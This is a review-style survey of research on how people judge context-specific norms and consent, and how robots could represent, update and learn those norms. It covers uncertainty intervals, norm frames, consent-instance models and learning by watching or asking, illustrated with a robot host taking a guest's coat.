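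In the first experiment, 100 people each looked at pictures of four scenes and had a minute per picture to type actions. Some listed what people are allowed to do there, others what they are not allowed to do, and others what they are supposed to do. Of those listing permissions for the library, 84% mentioned reading and 68% studying, but only 32% mentioned using computers. Permissions differed greatly between scenes. Of the 56 actions in the top seven for each scene, only five appeared for more than one scene.

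People may leave an action off such a list because it doesn't come to mind. In the second experiment, 360 people therefore judged specific actions, 14 for each picture. Seven were actions that participants in the first experiment had often listed for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. Participants asked to judge permissions accepted 97.2% of the actions from the scene's own list and 66.1% of those from other scenes. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%, and the actions from other scenes included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant). People were more lenient about the jogging path, where they accepted 75% of the actions from other scenes.

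The setting clearly matters, but less than the first experiment suggests, since people accepted about two-thirds of the actions taken from other settings. The results are also only indirect evidence about consent, because reading, walking and washing one's hands mostly affect nobody else. Whether someone may run in a library is a different question from whether they may move another reader's books.

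Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, found that prohibitions were less specific to a scene than prescriptions (things people are supposed to do). In their listing experiment, they told participants which role to imagine, such as a farm worker at a vegetable harvest, because a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant have different norms. Among the ten most common answers for each scene, 87.5% of prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. People also listed fewer prohibitions and agreed less about them.

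In a second experiment, people judged actions one at a time, taking about 1.5 seconds to confirm a scene's own prohibitions and 1.1 seconds to confirm its prescriptions. This experiment has the same design and number of recruits as the 2017 one, and its results for permissions are nearly identical, so it is probably a fuller analysis of the same data. However, Malle and colleagues repeated the listing experiment with new participants, 120 for each type of norm, and found the same differences.

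Their explanation is that a place brings to mind what people should do there, whereas people recall a prohibition mainly when they consider the forbidden act. Some beaches allow nudity, so others need an explicit rule against it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. This is a problem for a designer who plans to ask hospital staff what a cleaning robot must not do. The robot might do things no human cleaner would consider, such as throwing away every piece of folded card, and the staff would not think to mention them. Showing the staff particular actions and asking about each one would probably work better.

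Malle and colleagues also asked some people what they would want to do in each scene. The answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly different, which supports treating norms and preferences separately.

The eight scenes were very different from one another. Malle and colleagues expect eight kinds of eating place to share more norms, although formal and informal restaurants still differ. A robot waiter that moves from a café to an expensive restaurant would need to know those finer differences, which neither paper tested. Malle and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how people tell one context from another.

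### How strong a norm is

The experiments sorted actions into permitted, prescribed and prohibited, as logicians usually do, but people make finer distinctions. For example, talking on the phone in a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing another passenger to the ground. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle ran four studies in which people ranked or rated the words they use for such differences.

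In the last study, 190 people rated the strength of both prohibitions and prescriptions on a scale from 1 to 11, and Malle selected the words that they reliably distinguished. The prohibitions ranged from "frowned upon" (4.25) through "objectionable" (5.89), "unacceptable" (7.31) and "barred" (9.47) to "forbidden" (10.58). The prescriptions ranged from "suggested" (5.36) through "encouraged", "called for" and "expected" to "required" (10.30).

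With a scale like this, a change of setting can make an act worse without turning it from permitted to prohibited. Most people would probably say a phone call is frowned upon in a quiet train carriage and forbidden in an exam. A robot can also use the grade to judge roughly how sure it should be that a person consents. If a host misreads a guest, reaching for his coat is a small blunder, but beginning a body search is far more serious.

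Malle's participants rated the words without applying them to particular acts. The studies therefore show that people order the words similarly, but not how strong any given norm is. Malle also leaves open whether a word such as "unacceptable" is equally strong when people apply it to different acts.

### Jumping a queue

The list of features leaves out the reason for an act. A deli customer who drops his spoon while eating soup can probably get another without queuing, but one who wants a second soda should probably wait, even if serving him takes no longer. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) used these and 23 other scenarios to study when people accept queue-jumping. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 after attention checks. Each participant read about one place (a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check) and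 answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable in each case.

The share of people who accepted queue-jumping varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. If people had followed a simple rule, such as "no cutting" or "no cutting unless you want something other than the main service", they would have given nearly unanimous answers.

Participants also rated how much each case would help or harm the people in the queue, the person who jumped it, and, if all people in that situation did the same, everyone else. This last rating correlated most strongly with whether participants accepted the act. The benefit to the queue-jumper seemed to have no effect, which is surprising because some of the scenarios involve urgent need, such as a diabetic who needs sugar.

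Awad and colleagues use the question about everyone as a stand-in for asking whether all those affected would agree. They compare it to taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk when you know the colleague would consent, because he or she may want some of yours another day. This is close to presumed consent, but a robot sent to fetch a spoon could ask the person at the front of the queue.

People also judged skipping the queue differently at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom. The researchers found no significant difference between the deli and the bathroom. The airport result may reflect people's reasons for skipping the queue rather than the place, because the scenarios at each place involved different reasons. A better test would have used the same reasons in all three places.

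In a later summary of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that their best model predicted about 79% of individual answers from the place, the reason and the ratings of how the act would affect people. A robot facing a real queue would not have those ratings.

### Other societies, and robots

All these participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, so the results are weak evidence about how norms vary around the world. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. They rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as eating, kissing and arguing, in 10 situations, such as a library, a restaurant and a funeral.

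Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity tended to be more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people find vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that is inconsiderate in a particular situation. Eriksson and colleagues also compared 26 societies with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive in general but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A robot's store of norms would therefore need to be adapted to each society and updated over time.

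At least 55% of the participants were students. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which uses the same survey, notes that the samples were not nationally representative. But three measures of values from the survey correlated fairly well with those from representative samples (between 0.73 and 0.85 across societies), so the data are probably good enough for comparing societies.

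Culture affects the signals of consent too. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a customer might show willingness by smiling as the waiter reaches for the plate. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people may read a smile at a stranger as warmth in one society and as rudeness or flirtation in another. Customs can also differ between neighbouring homes. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes 11 episodes with reversed house rules, which help show whether a robot is following the house's rules or just general custom.

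All the surveys of norms described above asked about human conduct, and people may judge robots differently. Sarathy and colleagues raise the possibility that people hold robots to a higher standard on asking for consent, but leave the question open.

Some evidence from economic games suggests that people do not simply apply human norms to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), participants judged how appropriate it was for a person or a language model to divide money in various ways. When the recipient had no say, they rated offers from machines as less appropriate than offers from humans, though they did not object to machines enforcing norms. Dividing money is very different from taking someone's coat, so this shows only that the norms for robots could differ from those for people.

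People also disagree about whether robots should be in public spaces at all. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey in which German participants were more accepting of autonomous cleaning robots in public spaces than Japanese participants were.

A robot could be more or less acceptable than a person doing the same task. A patient who is embarrassed to have a nurse wash him may prefer a robot, while someone who takes no notice of a human cleaner in a public toilet may object strongly to a cleaning robot with a camera. The robot has the same role in the same place as the human, so designers would also have to treat its body and sensors as part of the context.

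## Representing norms and permissions

A robot host needs to store both the standing norm that a host must not take a guest's coat and the fact that a particular guest has just let it take his. The norm applies before the guest arrives and after he leaves, and his consent suspends it only for that robot and that coat. The robot needs the norm to know which actions require permission, and a record of permissions to know which guests have agreed.

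Computer scientists have mostly worked on representing norms separately from representing consent. Consent is not covered by the best-developed formats for norms. The most detailed format for consent assumes that the norms are already specified.

### Norms and their contexts

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy and colleagues write every norm as a statement that an action A is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a context C. A can also be a state, such as being quiet, and the statement can be negated, as in "not obligatory". For the robot host, one norm would be "in a restaurant, taking a guest's coat is forbidden".

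In their paper on the experiments with pictures of scenes, Sarathy and colleagues wrote the same norms as if-then rules, such as "if you are in a library, then yelling is forbidden". Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, warn that the "if" of ordinary logic works badly for norms. One reason is that logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its condition is false. A robot in a restaurant would therefore have to accept "if I am in a library, I must yell", because it is not in a library. They instead treat "forbidden" as a relation between an action and a context, as the form with C and A does.

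They also doubt that C can be a long list of conditions that must all hold, because no two libraries share every feature. A robot could instead use the features it sees to estimate how likely it is to be in a library, and then apply the library's norms. Alternatively, it could link norms directly to features without identifying the place, so that seeing somebody else's phone would be enough to apply the norm against picking it up. The second method would handle a coat on a stranger's shoulders, which is off limits almost anywhere. But the robot has to know that it is in a restaurant to understand "May I?"

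### Uncertainty intervals

A robot will often be unsure what a place allows, so Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an uncertainty interval between two numbers from 0 to 1. The lower number is how strongly the evidence supports the norm. The upper number is how possible the norm remains given the evidence, which is 1 minus the support for the opposite. The idea comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory and allows some of the weight of evidence to stay uncommitted to either side.

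Their example is a set of five norms for a library. The last three columns of the table follow from the intervals.

| Norm in a library | Interval | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
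| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The interval [0, 0.3] means that the robot has no evidence for an obligation to talk and a good deal of evidence against one, so it can be fairly confident there isn't one. The interval [0.3, 0.6] means that the evidence for a ban on talking is mixed. For example, the robot may have seen a sign asking for silence and then a group of people chatting at the checkout desk.

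Both intervals are 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the second as wider. The robot has the same amount of uncommitted evidence about each norm, and the intervals differ only in position.

The interval's width matters in other cases. The intervals [0, 1] and [0.5, 0.5] have the same centre, but a robot with the first has no evidence about the norm, while a robot with the second has plenty of evidence that is evenly split. Watching more visitors would help the first robot but probably not the second, which might do better to ask a librarian.

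An interval also does not show how strong a norm is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose a separate scale for how strongly a community demands something, on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 required. On that scale, 0.45 for talking would mean that people may talk or not as they like. The interval [0.3, 0.6] is also centred on 0.45, but it means that the robot can't tell whether talking is banned. If a programmer confused the two scales, the robot would treat uncertainty about a ban as permission to talk.

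### Norm frames

A robot in a library doesn't need norms about funerals, so Sarathy and colleagues group norms into norm frames. A norm frame is a set of norms that share one context and one type, such as everything permitted in a library. The five norms in the table belong to three frames: one with two obligations, one with two prohibitions and one with a single permission.

Frames reduce the number of norms a robot has to check. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that comparing every step of every plan with every known norm could quickly take too much computation. They suggest that a robot should start with the usually short list of things its current context requires, and ask for clarification if a goal is not on that list.

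The frames do not record how norms of different types are related. In the table, the evidence for an obligation to be quiet is strong, but the evidence for a ban on talking is weak. The two findings are consistent only if people can talk quietly. To tell whether the two norms conflict, a robot would need to know how talking, whispering and being quiet are related, and a designer would have to supply that knowledge separately.

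### Cue rules and norm records

In their 2019 article, Sarathy and colleagues suggest a simpler format for consent, with rules that link a consent cue directly to a behaviour. One such rule might be "if the guest extends his arms after you ask, take his coat". People can read these rules to find out why the robot acted, and Sarathy and colleagues note that the format suits robots that learn from spoken instructions.

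A cue rule does not record which norm made the cue necessary, what else the guest has agreed to, or when the permission ends. The designer would need separate rules for an arriving guest, a departing guest and a passenger at airport security. Cue rules are probably good enough for a robot that does one job in one place, but they would become hard to manage in a hospital.

In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) give each norm its own record with four entries: the context, the behaviour, an evaluation (such as obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a prevalence, from "never" to "continuously". They call this record a norm frame too, but "norm record" is a clearer name because it holds a single norm. Their record for eating on a bus has the evaluation "omissible" (nobody has to do it) and the prevalence "rarely".

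A system that records how common an action is separately from how acceptable it is can represent both that people often cheat and that they shouldn't. This would be useful for consent, because if hospital staff often moved patients' belongings without asking, a robot that recorded only common behavior would do the same.

Olson and Forbus also attach intervals to the evaluations. In their example, a system gets conflicting evidence about eating on the bus from a driver, two friends, a stranger and a sign. It assigns the interval [0.47, 0.48] to both "optional" and "impermissible". The intervals are narrow because the system has a lot of evidence, even though that evidence doesn't favor either evaluation.

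The researchers tested the system on 100 sentences that stated a norm and 135 that did not. It found a norm in all of the first group and in 4 of the second, and then answered all 94 test questions correctly. The sentences were simple, such as "You should not eat in the bathroom", and the researchers had written some of them. The format can clearly represent norms like these, but restaurant guests seldom state norms so explicitly.

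### Statements that override earlier ones

People also change their minds about what they allow. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use the example of Karli, who first says "Do not share my medical records". After she marries, she lets the system tell her husband which prescriptions she takes, and once she has children, she wants them to know about her health conditions. The system stores each statement as a time-stamped norm record and has to work out what Karli currently allows.

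*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) describes a system that follows permissions and bans set by a person named Karli. In the stricter of its two settings, the system treats everything she has not permitted as forbidden. A later ban cancels an earlier permission that falls entirely within it. If a ban is narrower than a permission or only partly overlaps with it, the ban takes precedence wherever both apply, whichever came first. For example, Karli allows the system to share her medical records but not to tell her husband about her prescriptions. When her daughter asks about her health, the system answers. When her husband asks whether she takes a certain medicine, the system infers that answering would both share her records and reveal a prescription to him, so it refuses.

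To lift this ban, Karli would have to mention her husband and her prescriptions. A later, broader statement such as "You may share my medical records" would not be enough. That seems a sensible rule for consent, because having to repeat herself would harm Karli less than a lax system that could reveal something she wanted to keep private.

For simple acts such as walking or sitting, Olson and colleagues recommend the opposite setting, in which anything not forbidden is permitted. A robot host would need both settings. It should be free to choose a route to the cloakroom, but it should not search a guest's pockets without permission.

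Olson and colleagues tested the method with SocialBot, a dialogue program, on 1,536 artificial conversations that covered every type of conflict between two norms. SocialBot answered correctly in all of them. Because the program follows fixed rules, the result mostly confirms that it applies them properly. All the conversations were about whether to reveal someone's likes and dislikes, and the method handles only one person's wishes at a time.

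Karli's statements come close to grants of consent, but the records leave out why somebody wanted the information and what they promised to do with it. Both can affect whether a person agrees.

### Singh's argument for consent

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that AI researchers should represent consent itself. Singh uses "responsible autonomy" to mean that a software agent acts responsibly while it is running, rather than that its designers were careful.

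Software increasingly makes decisions that affect people without human involvement, and those people may contest the results. Singh thinks nobody can write fixed constraints that work well in every complex setting, so agents have to work out during an interaction what they may do. In doing so, they have to respect other people's values and preferences as well as promote those of their own user. Singh regards consent as the natural basis for this, because people exercise their autonomy by giving or refusing it, and others recognise that autonomy by asking. For example, before a program posts Alice's picture of herself with her friends, it should make sure that Alice and her friends all consent.

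Websites and apps already ask for consent, but Singh objects that software treats the user's click as a bare fact and cannot reason about it. Users also tend to accept whatever terms a company offers, because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable.

Singh goes further and says that, ideally, anyone an action might adversely affect must consent to it. This is too demanding for a robot in a public place. A delivery robot that takes the last space in a lift makes other people wait, but it would be strange for it to ask for their consent first.

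Singh also discusses a problem with John Locke's argument that laws bind people because they consent to them. Locke counted simply living in a country as consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent an empty idea, since people who never agreed are governed in the same way. A restaurant's norms likewise apply to guests who have never thought about them. Consent can release people from particular norms, but these examples suggest that a robot cannot derive all of its norms from consent, which is another reason to store the two separately.

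### A record for each grant of consent

Singh's paper sets out a research agenda but does not include a working model. Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025) supply one in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. They define consent as an act that removes the usual consequences of breaking a norm, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions. The norm must protect a person's "sovereignty" over their body, goods and knowledge. They take the hybrid philosophical view that consent requires both a state of mind and a signal, although the model can record only the signal.

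Their model represents each grant of consent as a consent instance with five parts:

- the giver, G
- the receiver, R
- the norms they have agreed on, N
- the receiver's stated goal, g
- the action, t, which consists of an effect, p, and the resource it uses or affects, r

If any of these changes, the parties need a new consent instance. So a guest who lets a robot take his coat to the cloakroom has not agreed to have it lent to someone else.

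The agreed norms usually include an authorisation and a commitment. In the authorisation, G allows R to perform the action from when a start condition holds until an expiry condition holds. In the commitment, R promises that if it brings about the effect p, it will also achieve the goal g. The parties can add other norms; for example, someone who lends a car for moving house may forbid the borrower to park it in a dangerous street. A person who offers consent without being asked can leave out the commitment.

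Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Facebook, which allegedly stored biometric data from users' photos without consent while suggesting whom to tag. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan a photo. The authorisation starts when the user uploads the photo and expires if the user deletes the account. Facebook commits to suggesting a tag once it has scanned the photo. The ban on storing biometric data stays in force because nothing in the agreement lifts it.

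Before acting, an agent looks up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it or already has an authorisation, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it has to state a goal and negotiate with the owner. From then on, the consent instance is in one of seven states.

| State | Meaning | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties have not yet agreed on the norms | No |
| Deferred | They failed to agree | Yes |
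| Active | They agreed, and the norms are in force | No |
| Unrealised | The authorisation expired before the receiver acted | Yes |
| Renegotiate | One of the parties withdrew | Yes |
| Honoured | The receiver kept all the norms and reached the goal | Yes |
| Violated | Someone broke at least one of the norms | Yes |

"Renegotiate" is a confusing name for a final state. It means this consent is over, though the parties may then agree on a new one.

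### The coat case in both formats

Suppose that the host at the expensive restaurant is a robot. The consent instance for the guest's coat could look like this:

- **Giver and receiver:** the guest and the robot
- **Action:** taking off the coat (the effect is "coat taken" and the resource is the coat)
- **Goal:** the robot has looked after the coat and returned it
- **Authorisation:** it starts when the guest is standing at the entrance and expires when he sits down
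- **Commitment:** if the robot has taken the coat, it will return it

The next table follows the case in both formats. The intervals are invented.

| Moment | Norms that apply | Intended state of the consent instance |
|---|---|---|
| The guest walks in | Taking his coat is forbidden [0.9, 1]; offering to take it is permitted [0.95, 1] | None yet |
| The robot says "May I?" | The same | Negotiating |
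| He extends his arms | Taking his coat is permitted [0.95, 1]; patting him down is forbidden [0.95, 1] | Active |
| The coat is in the cloakroom | Searching its pockets is forbidden [0.95, 1] | Active |
| He gets up to leave | Returning the coat is obligatory [0.95, 1] | Active |
| He has his coat back | Taking his coat is forbidden [0.9, 1] | Honoured |

The norm format can represent the guest's consent only as part of the context, as in "in a restaurant, with a guest who has agreed". The interval then measures how sure the robot is of the norm, not how sure it is that he agreed. The consent instance can't record this doubt either, because it is only active or inactive. If the guest was only stretching, neither format would show that the robot had been unsure about the gesture.

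The coat example also exposes a fault in how the model handles time. Apeiron and colleagues count a commitment as violated whenever the action's effect holds and the goal does not. By this definition, the robot breaks its promise as soon as it has the coat, and the consent instance is in the Violated state throughout dinner. The fault is hard to notice in the Facebook example, because a program can suggest a tag almost immediately after scanning a photo. Adding a deadline would fix it, for instance by counting the promise as broken only if the guest has been waiting at the door for more than two minutes.

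### If the guest changes his mind

If the guest has one arm out of his coat when he says, "Actually, I'll keep it on," both formats correctly require the robot to stop taking the coat. In the norm format, the context no longer includes his agreement, so taking the coat is forbidden again. In the consent model, the instance moves from Active to Renegotiate and the authorisation ends.

But neither format specifies how the robot should stop if the guest withdraws consent while it is taking off his coat. Letting go would leave the coat hanging off one shoulder, but helping him back into it would mean handling his clothes without authorisation. A designer could add a standing norm that a robot should undo what it has begun when someone withdraws consent, unless the person objects to that too.

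A withdrawal during dinner is harder for the model to handle. Suppose the guest feels cold and asks for his coat. The model's monitoring algorithm checks whether the consent has expired, been violated, been honoured by the receiver or been withdrawn, in that order, and stops at the first that applies. Because the coat is gone and not yet back, the algorithm labels the consent Violated and never registers the withdrawal. Checking for withdrawal first would be safer.

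That change would create another problem, because withdrawal cancels the whole consent instance, including the robot's commitment to return the coat. Apeiron and colleagues also let the receiver withdraw, so the robot could cancel its own promise while the coat was still in the cloakroom. The duty to return people's belongings should therefore be a standing norm that lasts whatever happens to the agreement.

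### One owner for each resource

Apeiron and colleagues assume for simplicity that every resource has exactly one owner, which causes difficulties even in ordinary places. When the customer goes to the restroom and leaves a bag on the seat, the bar's robot would conclude that it needs nobody's consent to clear away the customer's mug, because the bar owns it. In the hospital room, the patient owns the empty food containers, so a cleaning robot would have to ask about each one unless the hospital gave cleaners a standing authorisation for used containers.

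The shared library table is harder to represent. The library owns it, so under the model, a robot about to move books across a reader's half would ask the librarian for permission instead of the reader. A designer would have to list each half as a separate resource that belongs to whoever is sitting there.

In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, a summary of doctoral research, Apeiron (2025) plans to extend the model to consent from several people and to shared resources. For example, some people in a group photo may be happy for an agent to post it while others are not.

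### The body as a resource

Treating a person's body as one of their possessions is practical because the same procedure stops a robot from taking their coat or grabbing their wrist. But a patient who lets a robot feel her pulse allows only one kind of contact with one part of her body, and to record this, a designer would have to list her body parts as separate resources. The robot also can't return a touch as it can return a coat.

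According to Sarathy and colleagues, a guest who lets a host take his coat consents to the physical contact as well as to the host taking his property. An action in Apeiron and colleagues' model has only one resource, so the designer has to split taking the coat into two actions or leave the contact out. Leaving it out would be a mistake, since some guests would gladly hand over a coat but do not want a robot to take it off them.

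Haklidir proposes a format that deals with bodies better than the one from Apeiron and colleagues. It records who consents, the types of action, the places (rooms or regions of the body), a start and end time, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the consent on to another robot, which it may not do by default. It doesn't record the robot's goal or which robot received the consent, both of which Apeiron and colleagues include. A care robot would probably need the entries from both formats.

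### Consent that lasts until someone revokes it

In Apeiron and colleagues' model, consent lasts until somebody withdraws or the receiver has used it, unless the parties choose an expiry condition. In their example, a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep. The child still has permission, although the parent is no longer thinking about it.

This works for the car but less well for a patient who agrees in the morning that a robot may help her wash. If the robot is busy until the evening and her family is visiting by then, the consent instance is still active, but it would be wrong to start washing her. Haklidir requires an end time for every consent, which seems the better default for anything involving a person's body. The designer still has to choose the end time, and if it is short, the robot has to ask the patient more often.

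### Which actions need a norm

With all of these formats, the designer must decide what counts as one action. Sarathy and colleagues think a robot might need consent to swing an arm or pick up an object, but they would not have it ask about every motor movement. They add that the object can matter, since carrying knives is different from carrying roses.

When a guest agrees to let a robot take his coat, "taking the coat" seems about the right size of action for the robot to represent, because that is how the guest would describe what he agreed to. If the robot divides this into smaller actions, it has to ask separately about the collar and each sleeve. It might treat a broader action, such as "looking after the guest", as covering a search of his pockets.

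Apeiron notes that the model fixes only the authorised action and the promised goal, so the agent can adapt the steps in between. That freedom is useful for a program arranging a meeting but riskier for a robot host, which could turn the guest round by the shoulders to reach his second sleeve. A designer can add prohibitions to limit such steps, but it is hard to think of them all in advance.

A robot does some things without deciding to, such as looking at someone or moving round an obstacle. Sarathy and colleagues point out that consent can affect this automatic behaviour too, so a robot needs a way to suppress it. For example, a care robot that normally turns its camera towards any movement should be able to look away while a patient undresses.

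### Tests of the consent model

Apeiron and colleagues illustrate their algorithms with nine cases, all based on the Facebook example. They say the main limitations of their work are that they did not test the model with users or in a working system. The doctoral summary describes a planned user study that would compare the model's outcomes with what people expect to happen.

*Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, uses the consent model in simulations where agents with three different personas share resources. The simulations vary how sensitive the agents are to consent. The thesis also finds that large language models can take in the model and reason about it.

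Simulations like these can show what happens across a group when some members care less about consent than others. They are weak evidence about robots and people, because the designer decides how the simulated agents behave and what counts as their consent. They also concern resource sharing, where the model's treatment of a body as something a person owns matters less. A better test for robots would compare the model with people's judgements of cases like the coat, including the guest who changes his mind halfway.

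## Learning the norms of a place

A robot that starts work on a hospital ward needs to know the ward's norms. Its designers cannot supply all of them in advance, because customs differ between wards and staff will forget to mention some prohibitions. The robot has to learn the rest by watching people, asking them, listening to what they say others should do, or using a large model trained on text and images from elsewhere.

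Suppose it needs to know whether it may clear greeting cards from patients' bedside tables. Each source gives it a different kind of evidence.

| Source | What the robot might learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Three cleaners threw cards away | Whether the patients minded, or had agreed beforehand |
| Asking | A nurse answers "no" | Whether other wards have the same rule |
| Being told | A nurse says, "You don't have to clear the cards" | Whether the robot may clear them if it wants to |
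| A large model | People should respect each other's belongings | Whether an old card on this ward counts as a belonging or as rubbish |

### Updating an interval after each observation

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy and colleagues gave a method for adjusting a norm's uncertainty interval whenever new evidence arrives. They call the lower end the belief in the norm and the upper end its plausibility. A robot that has just arrived starts every norm at [0, 1].

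The robot treats each person or sign as a source that endorses some norms and rejects others. If a visitor is reading in the library, the robot records a "yes" for the norm that reading is permitted. It can also record a "no", or leave a blank where it has no information. It then updates each norm N using the new observation d in three steps.

1. It works out how far d by itself supports N. The belief is Bel(N given d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d and not N)], and the plausibility is Pl(N given d) = Pl(N and d) / [Pl(N and d) + Bel(d and not N)]. If the source clearly endorses the norm, "d and not N" is impossible, so both fractions equal 1. If the source clearly rejects it, both equal 0.
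2. It sets two weights that add up to 1: p1 for what it had already learned and p2 for the new observation.
3. It multiplies the old belief by p1, multiplies the result of the first step by p2, and adds the two. It does the same for plausibility.

The designer chooses the weights. With 0.9 for old evidence and 0.1 for new, ten people who endorse a norm and one who rejects it have the following effect.

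| Latest observation | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First yes | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | 0.90 |
| Second yes | 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Tenth yes | 0.65 | 1 | 0.35 |
| One no | 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.59 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the interval became narrower even though somebody disagreed. A clear answer adds the same amount to both belief and plausibility, so that amount cancels out when one subtracts belief from plausibility. Each observation therefore multiplies the width by 0.9, whatever the answer was. If ten people answered no and yes in turn, starting with no, the robot would end up with about [0.34, 0.69], which has the same width as the interval it gets from ten people who all agree.

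With fixed weights, the width of the interval depends only on how many clear answers the robot has had. Disagreement moves only the centre. Sarathy and colleagues write that the remaining uncertainty reflects the imperfect agreement among people, but a designer should not rely on this, because a robot that took a narrow interval as a sign of consensus would be wrong about every custom on which people disagree.

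The order of the observations matters too, because later ones count more. Five rejections followed by five endorsements give about [0.41, 0.76], while the same answers in the opposite order give about [0.24, 0.59]. This extra weight on recent observations helps if customs change, but a robot that finished its training during a noisy school visit would misjudge the library's norms. To make all observations count equally, a designer could reduce the weight of each new observation, from 1/2 for the first to 1/3 for the second, and so on.

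### From the library to the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The evidence came from their survey of what people consider permitted in everyday scenes. In the survey, 42% said talking was permitted in the library, while everyone said it was permitted in the boardroom.

One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the doorway and attributed its observations there to both rooms, to varying degrees. The table gives some of the intervals they learned.

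| Permitted action | Share of people who agreed | Sure agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

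The sure agent's intervals included the true share for all ten norms that had data. The unsure agent's intervals did so for only four, although some of the misses were tiny. Its intervals for talking missed in both rooms, because evidence from the boardroom made talking look more acceptable in the library, and evidence from the library made it look less acceptable in the boardroom.

The unsure agent also had narrower intervals, about 0.22 wide for these actions compared with 0.37 for the sure agent, because it used the doorway observations twice, once for each room. Its conclusions were worse even though it had more data. It also narrowed its interval for drinking in the library, where nobody had supplied any evidence, while the sure agent correctly stayed at [0, 1].

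In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy and colleagues ran the same algorithm on 30 people's judgements about a library and a jogging path. It learned different norms for running in the two places. When there was no confusion between the contexts, its intervals approached the share of people who accepted each action.

Both tests were a little easier than learning in a real place, because the algorithm received survey answers instead of watching people. Survey participants answered yes or no for every action. A library visitor who sits and reads shows that reading is accepted, but reveals little about almost any other action. She might be silent because talking is forbidden, or because she came alone. To learn prohibitions by watching, a robot would mostly have to notice signs, frowns and people telling others off.

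Consent is especially hard to learn by watching. A robot might see a host take fifty coats and conclude that hosts may take guests' coats. If it overlooked the question and the extended arms that came first each time, it would have learned the action without the condition that made it acceptable.

### Asking in every new room

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used the same interval format with a real Pepper robot, which learned by asking. They drove it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State campus.

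In each place, Pepper turned its head from side to side and filmed for about 20 seconds. It compared the images with those of rooms it had already learned and either named the type of room or announced that the type was new. A human partner then typed in the correct name. Pepper was right in eight of the ten places, counting "new" as correct for the first room of each type.

Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was permitted to do there. It chose the actions to ask about at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching (capturing images) and walking around. The three questions took about 10 seconds. Ayub and Wagner limited the number of questions to avoid annoying the partner, but chose the limit of three arbitrarily.

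Pepper learned, for example, that it could talk loudly in kitchens but not in the other rooms, and that it could listen in classrooms. By the end, it still had no answer for 6 of the 30 combinations of room type and action. Asking questions at random wastes people's patience. It would make more sense for a robot to ask about the actions it is likely to take next, or those that would do the most harm if it guessed wrong.

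After a single answer, Pepper became completely certain and set the interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1]. When the partner said that quiet talking was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, the interval widened to [0, 0.5]. The results for kitchens suggest that a yes followed by a no gives [0.5, 1], although only the order of the answers differs. Conflicting answers therefore widen Pepper's intervals, whereas under the 2017 rule every clear answer narrows them. Robots using the two methods would misread each other's intervals if they exchanged what they had learned.

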